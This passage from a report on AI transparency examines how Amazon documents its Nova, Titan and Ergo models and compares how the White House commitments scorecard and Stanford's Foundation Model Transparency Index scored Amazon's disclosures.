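AWS revises its cards in place. Every card has a standard notice that it "will evolve" with customer feedback and as the service moves through its lifecycle. This is sensible for customers, who mostly want to know about the current version, but it makes the cards a poor historical record.

AWS announced the Nova Reel card in December 2024, when the model could make six-second videos. The current card is dated "as of" July 16, 2025 and also covers version 1.1, which makes videos of up to two minutes and was released on April 7, 100 days before that date. AWS may have revised the card more than once in between, but readers can't tell. The main safety percentages are for version 1.1 only, so the current card doesn't show how the original model performed.

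The table of contents in the Titan Image Generator card lists no revision history, and AWS does not appear to keep a public archive of superseded cards. Anyone who wants to know what AWS told customers in December 2024 has to find a copy in a web archive, if one was saved. A card with a recent date might also have replaced an older one, so each date in the timeline above shows only that a card existed by then.

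AWS can add later findings to a card by revising it in place, but it has not always done so. For example, it could have added the radiological finding from the January 2026 evaluation to the Nova 2 Lite card, but the card kept its December 2 date.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported on July 30 that Amazon was phasing out Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, among others, to concentrate on a single frontier model. AWS marked Nova Premier and Nova Sonic as "Legacy" and gave them the same end-of-life date in September. These models' documentation will still matter to anyone who has to explain a decision made with one of them.

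AWS does not seem to delete a model's card as soon as the model becomes unavailable. Titan Text Premier is no longer on the list of Amazon models available through Bedrock, but its card is still online. The standard notice does not commit AWS to keeping it there.

### Ergo, the newest model

The frontier model that Constantin described was due at the re:Invent conference, where Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Reuters' *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026) reported that Ergo is meant for coding and professional work. It is Amazon's first language model with open weights, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

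Amazon quickly documented Ergo's capabilities. Its launch announcement (Amazon, 2026) compared Ergo with 12 other models on 12 benchmarks, including several on which Ergo did badly. Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, close to the 75.2% of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Ergo scored 21.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 70.2%. Amazon's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also has a model card for Ergo. TrustList's *Ergo launch*, an entry in a software directory, dates the card to the day of release.

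It is unclear whether Amazon has published a severe-risk evaluation of Ergo. The one for Nova 2 Lite took at least 30 days, so it would not be unusual for Ergo's to be missing in the first week of December. A delay would matter more for Ergo, however, because people can run copies of it on their own computers. When Amazon finds a problem with a model it hosts, it can strengthen the filters for every customer, as it did with Nova 2 Lite. It can't do that for copies it doesn't host, and it can't withdraw them. A service card limited to Bedrock would not cover those copies either, and people could keep using them long after AWS stops offering the model.

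## How outside assessors scored Amazon

Two research projects have scored what Amazon publishes about its models. Amazon earned 86% for public reporting in the White House commitments scorecard, well above the average, and 39 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The projects used different criteria, but where these overlap, the findings mostly agree that Amazon describes its models and its safety work but often leaves out the test results.

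### The White House commitments scorecard

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the text, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met; press reports and leaks didn't count. The researchers began with technical reports, model cards and company policies, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. A zero can therefore mean that a company published no suitable evidence or that the search failed to find what it had published.

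The researchers stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024. The timing favored Amazon, which had released its first Nova models, with their cards and technical report, only that month. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship, the model they judged most capable or prominent. If they had stopped a month earlier, Amazon's flagship would presumably have been a Titan model.

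Amazon met 20 of the 30 indicators (66.7%), tying with Meta for fifth place. OpenAI scored 83.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. These totals come from the revised preprint, which dates from late September 2025 or later. Some companies have different totals in the conference version (Microsoft has 73.3% instead of 83.3%, for example), but Amazon's is the same. Its public reporting score also didn't change between the original August 2025 preprint and the revision.

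Public reporting was one of Amazon's better results. Amazon met six of the seven indicators (86%), while the average company met 64%. The table compares Amazon with four other companies.

| Part of the commitment | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | IBM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appropriate uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
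| Inappropriate uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of adversarial testing | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 86% | 100% | 86% | 86% | 71% |

Amazon lost its point because it described its adversarial testing without giving the results, and Google lost the same point for the same reason. OpenAI, which has the lowest score in the table, published such results but did not adequately describe its model's limitations and appropriate uses. A customer choosing a model might prefer Amazon's documents, while a safety researcher would probably get more from OpenAI's.

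Some of the criteria are fairly demanding. To earn the point for limitations, a company had to describe weaknesses of its own model, not of AI in general. For safety evaluations, it had to cover severe risks such as weapons or child safety. But a company could often meet a criterion by disclosing very little. Cohere, for example, earned its point for limitations by listing the languages its model supports. Amazon's score of six out of seven means that the company wrote something adequate about most of the subjects in the pledge, but the score is weak evidence of how useful the information was.

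The scorers also seem to have treated IBM more strictly than Amazon on safety evaluations. IBM lost the point for these because its report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Amazon kept the point, although its 2024 technical report gave almost no figures for its testing of weapons risks.

Under the first commitment, by contrast, Amazon's zero for external red teaming looks harsh. The criterion asks for a description of the outside team's role and activities, and Amazon's Nova report, which Wang and colleagues cite, names four outside testers and explains what each one did.

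The researchers acknowledge that these judgments are difficult. Two of them scored every company separately and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but companies met only about half of the indicators, so two people guessing at random would also have agreed about half the time. The whole team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion. Changing a single answer on public reporting moves a company's score there by 14 percentage points, which is the gap between Amazon and OpenAI.

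The scorecard covers one model per company at a single moment, so it cannot show whether Amazon documented its image generator on time. The criteria for public reporting also set no deadline. Amazon would probably earn the missing point if someone scored it again today, because its later risk evaluation of Nova Premier includes results from adversarial testing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

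The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores how much companies disclose about building, testing and distributing a flagship model. It uses 100 indicators, worth one point each.

| Edition | Amazon model | Amazon's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Titan Text | 12 | 37 |
| May 2024 | Titan Text Express | 41 | 58 |
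| 2025 | Nova Premier | 39 | About 40 |

The first score is so low partly because Titan Text was still in preview and did not yet have a service card.

Amazon's score fell by two points between 2024 and 2025, while the average fell by about 18, so Amazon went from 17 points below the average to roughly level with it. The researchers had also rewritten many of the indicators, so Amazon's lower score is poor evidence that it became more secretive.

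Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon's answer on each indicator in the 2025 edition and explains the score. Thirteen of the indicators cover capabilities, risks and safeguards, the subjects closest to the pledge. Amazon earned six of the 13 available points on these indicators.

| Subject | Points earned | Points missed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Listing the capabilities that Amazon trained for; publishing benchmark results | Code and prompts for repeating the tests; overlap between training data and test questions |
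| Risks | Listing the risks considered; naming the outside firms hired to evaluate them | Results for most of those risks; code and prompts for repeating the tests; the terms on which outsiders tested the model before release |
| Safeguards | Listing the safeguards; matching them to risks | The measured effect of the safeguards; code and prompts for repeating those measurements |

Amazon came fairly close to earning the first of the points it missed. It had published prompts for 12 of its 16 capability benchmarks and said it had used the official prompts for two of the other four. But Stanford CRFM required both prompts and code, and Amazon released no code.

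The missing figure for overlap between training data and benchmark questions is more important. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may be repeating memorized answers instead of working them out. Amazon's benchmark tables are the strongest part of its documentation, but without that figure readers can't tell how much memorized answers raised the scores.

Amazon named its outside testers and disclosed that it paid them, but did not say, for example, who controlled the release of their findings. Amazon's risk paper reports that the testers agreed with its conclusion that Nova Premier was safe to release. Their agreement carries more weight if they were free to publish a different view.

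To earn the point for the measured effect of safeguards, a company must report risk results from before and after it applied them. The comparison would help answer METR's question about whether filters had hidden some of Nova Premier's abilities. Customers could also see how much of the model's safety depends on protections that someone might get around.

### Why the two scores differ

The assessors disagreed most clearly about safety testing. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon a point for reporting safety evaluations, while Stanford CRFM gave it none for evaluating risks. Stanford CRFM's test was harder to pass because a company had to list the risks it had considered and publish precise results for most of them.

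Amazon listed five categories: severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, general safety, fairness, robustness, and privacy. It had numbers for the first two but acknowledged in its entry that it had none for the other three, so it fell one category short of the requirement.

Amazon might have had such a number, since its technical report on the model lists public benchmarks for safety without giving the scores. A bias score like the one in the Titan Text Premier card could have been enough.

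Stanford CRFM was generous in other ways. Amazon's general safety figure, over 90% safe responses to 2,400 harmful prompts, is an average across its Nova models, not a result for Nova Premier alone. The indicator also covers whether the company disclosed its results when it released the model, and the evaluation of severe risks came out at least about two months later. Neither problem appears in the reason given for the score.

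The two projects also scored different models. Wang and colleagues assessed Amazon after it had released the first Nova models, whereas Stanford CRFM scored Nova Premier. Amazon did worse on safety evaluations for Nova Premier, even though it had published far more about severe risks for that model. This makes the conflict between the scores more surprising, and only the difference in criteria explains it.

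The overall scores are even less comparable, because the index covers many things that Amazon never promised the White House it would report. The first 34 indicators concern training data, computing power, energy and water use, training methods, staffing and cost. Amazon earned only six of those 34 points, and 33 of the remaining 66. Some of this information would still be useful. For example, Amazon has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train Nova Premier, a figure that helps determine whether California's transparency law applies.

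None of the 100 indicators separately covers a model's limitations, although limitations are central to the pledge. Five indicators match the pledge's wording fairly closely: listing capabilities, testing them, listing risks, testing those, and stating permitted and prohibited uses. Amazon earned four of the five points, close to its 86% on the scorecard. It missed the point for the results of risk testing, and on the scorecard it missed the point for the results of adversarial testing.

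### What the index rewards

The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by saying that it does not do something. Amazon earned one point for stating that it does not coordinate evaluations with any government body, and another for stating that it gives no one special access to its Nova models. This scoring is reasonable for a transparency index, but it means a higher score does not necessarily indicate a safer company.

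The scores can be odd even as a measure of openness. Amazon received a point for explaining how outsiders can report flaws in its models, although its reporting program requires them to agree not to share their findings with anyone else. It received another point for a roadmap of future models because it had previously announced models in advance.

Amazon could also raise its score by supplying more information during the process. Its entry on the stages of Nova Premier's release first read "No disclosure". Amazon earned the point after an update explained that it had run a private test with internal and external customers for four to five weeks before general release. This gave the public information it might not otherwise have had. But it also means the score depends partly on how much effort a company puts into its answers, which makes it harder to compare Amazon with less cooperative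 companies.

Amazon could have scored better on the last indicator with more effort. The indicator requires a complete list of the commitments a company has made to governments. Amazon's list included the G7's code of conduct and the AI safety summits but left out the White House commitments, so Stanford CRFM withheld the point. The omission was probably an oversight, as with Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center.

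### An earlier review by journalists

Before either of these assessments of Nova, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Her article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), marked the first anniversary of the commitments in July 2024. Amazon replied, as did every other company except Inflection. According to Wang and colleagues, the article found evidence of progress on red teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on public reporting, information sharing and encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

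That assessment of public reporting is less favorable than Amazon's 86%, but it covers the companies as a group and predates the Nova models. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's. They also note that the article relied on brief replies from companies, whereas they themselves searched all the public documents they could find.

All three assessments relied mainly on what the companies had written about themselves, although the article also drew on comments from outside researchers. None involved testing Amazon's models to check its published figures.
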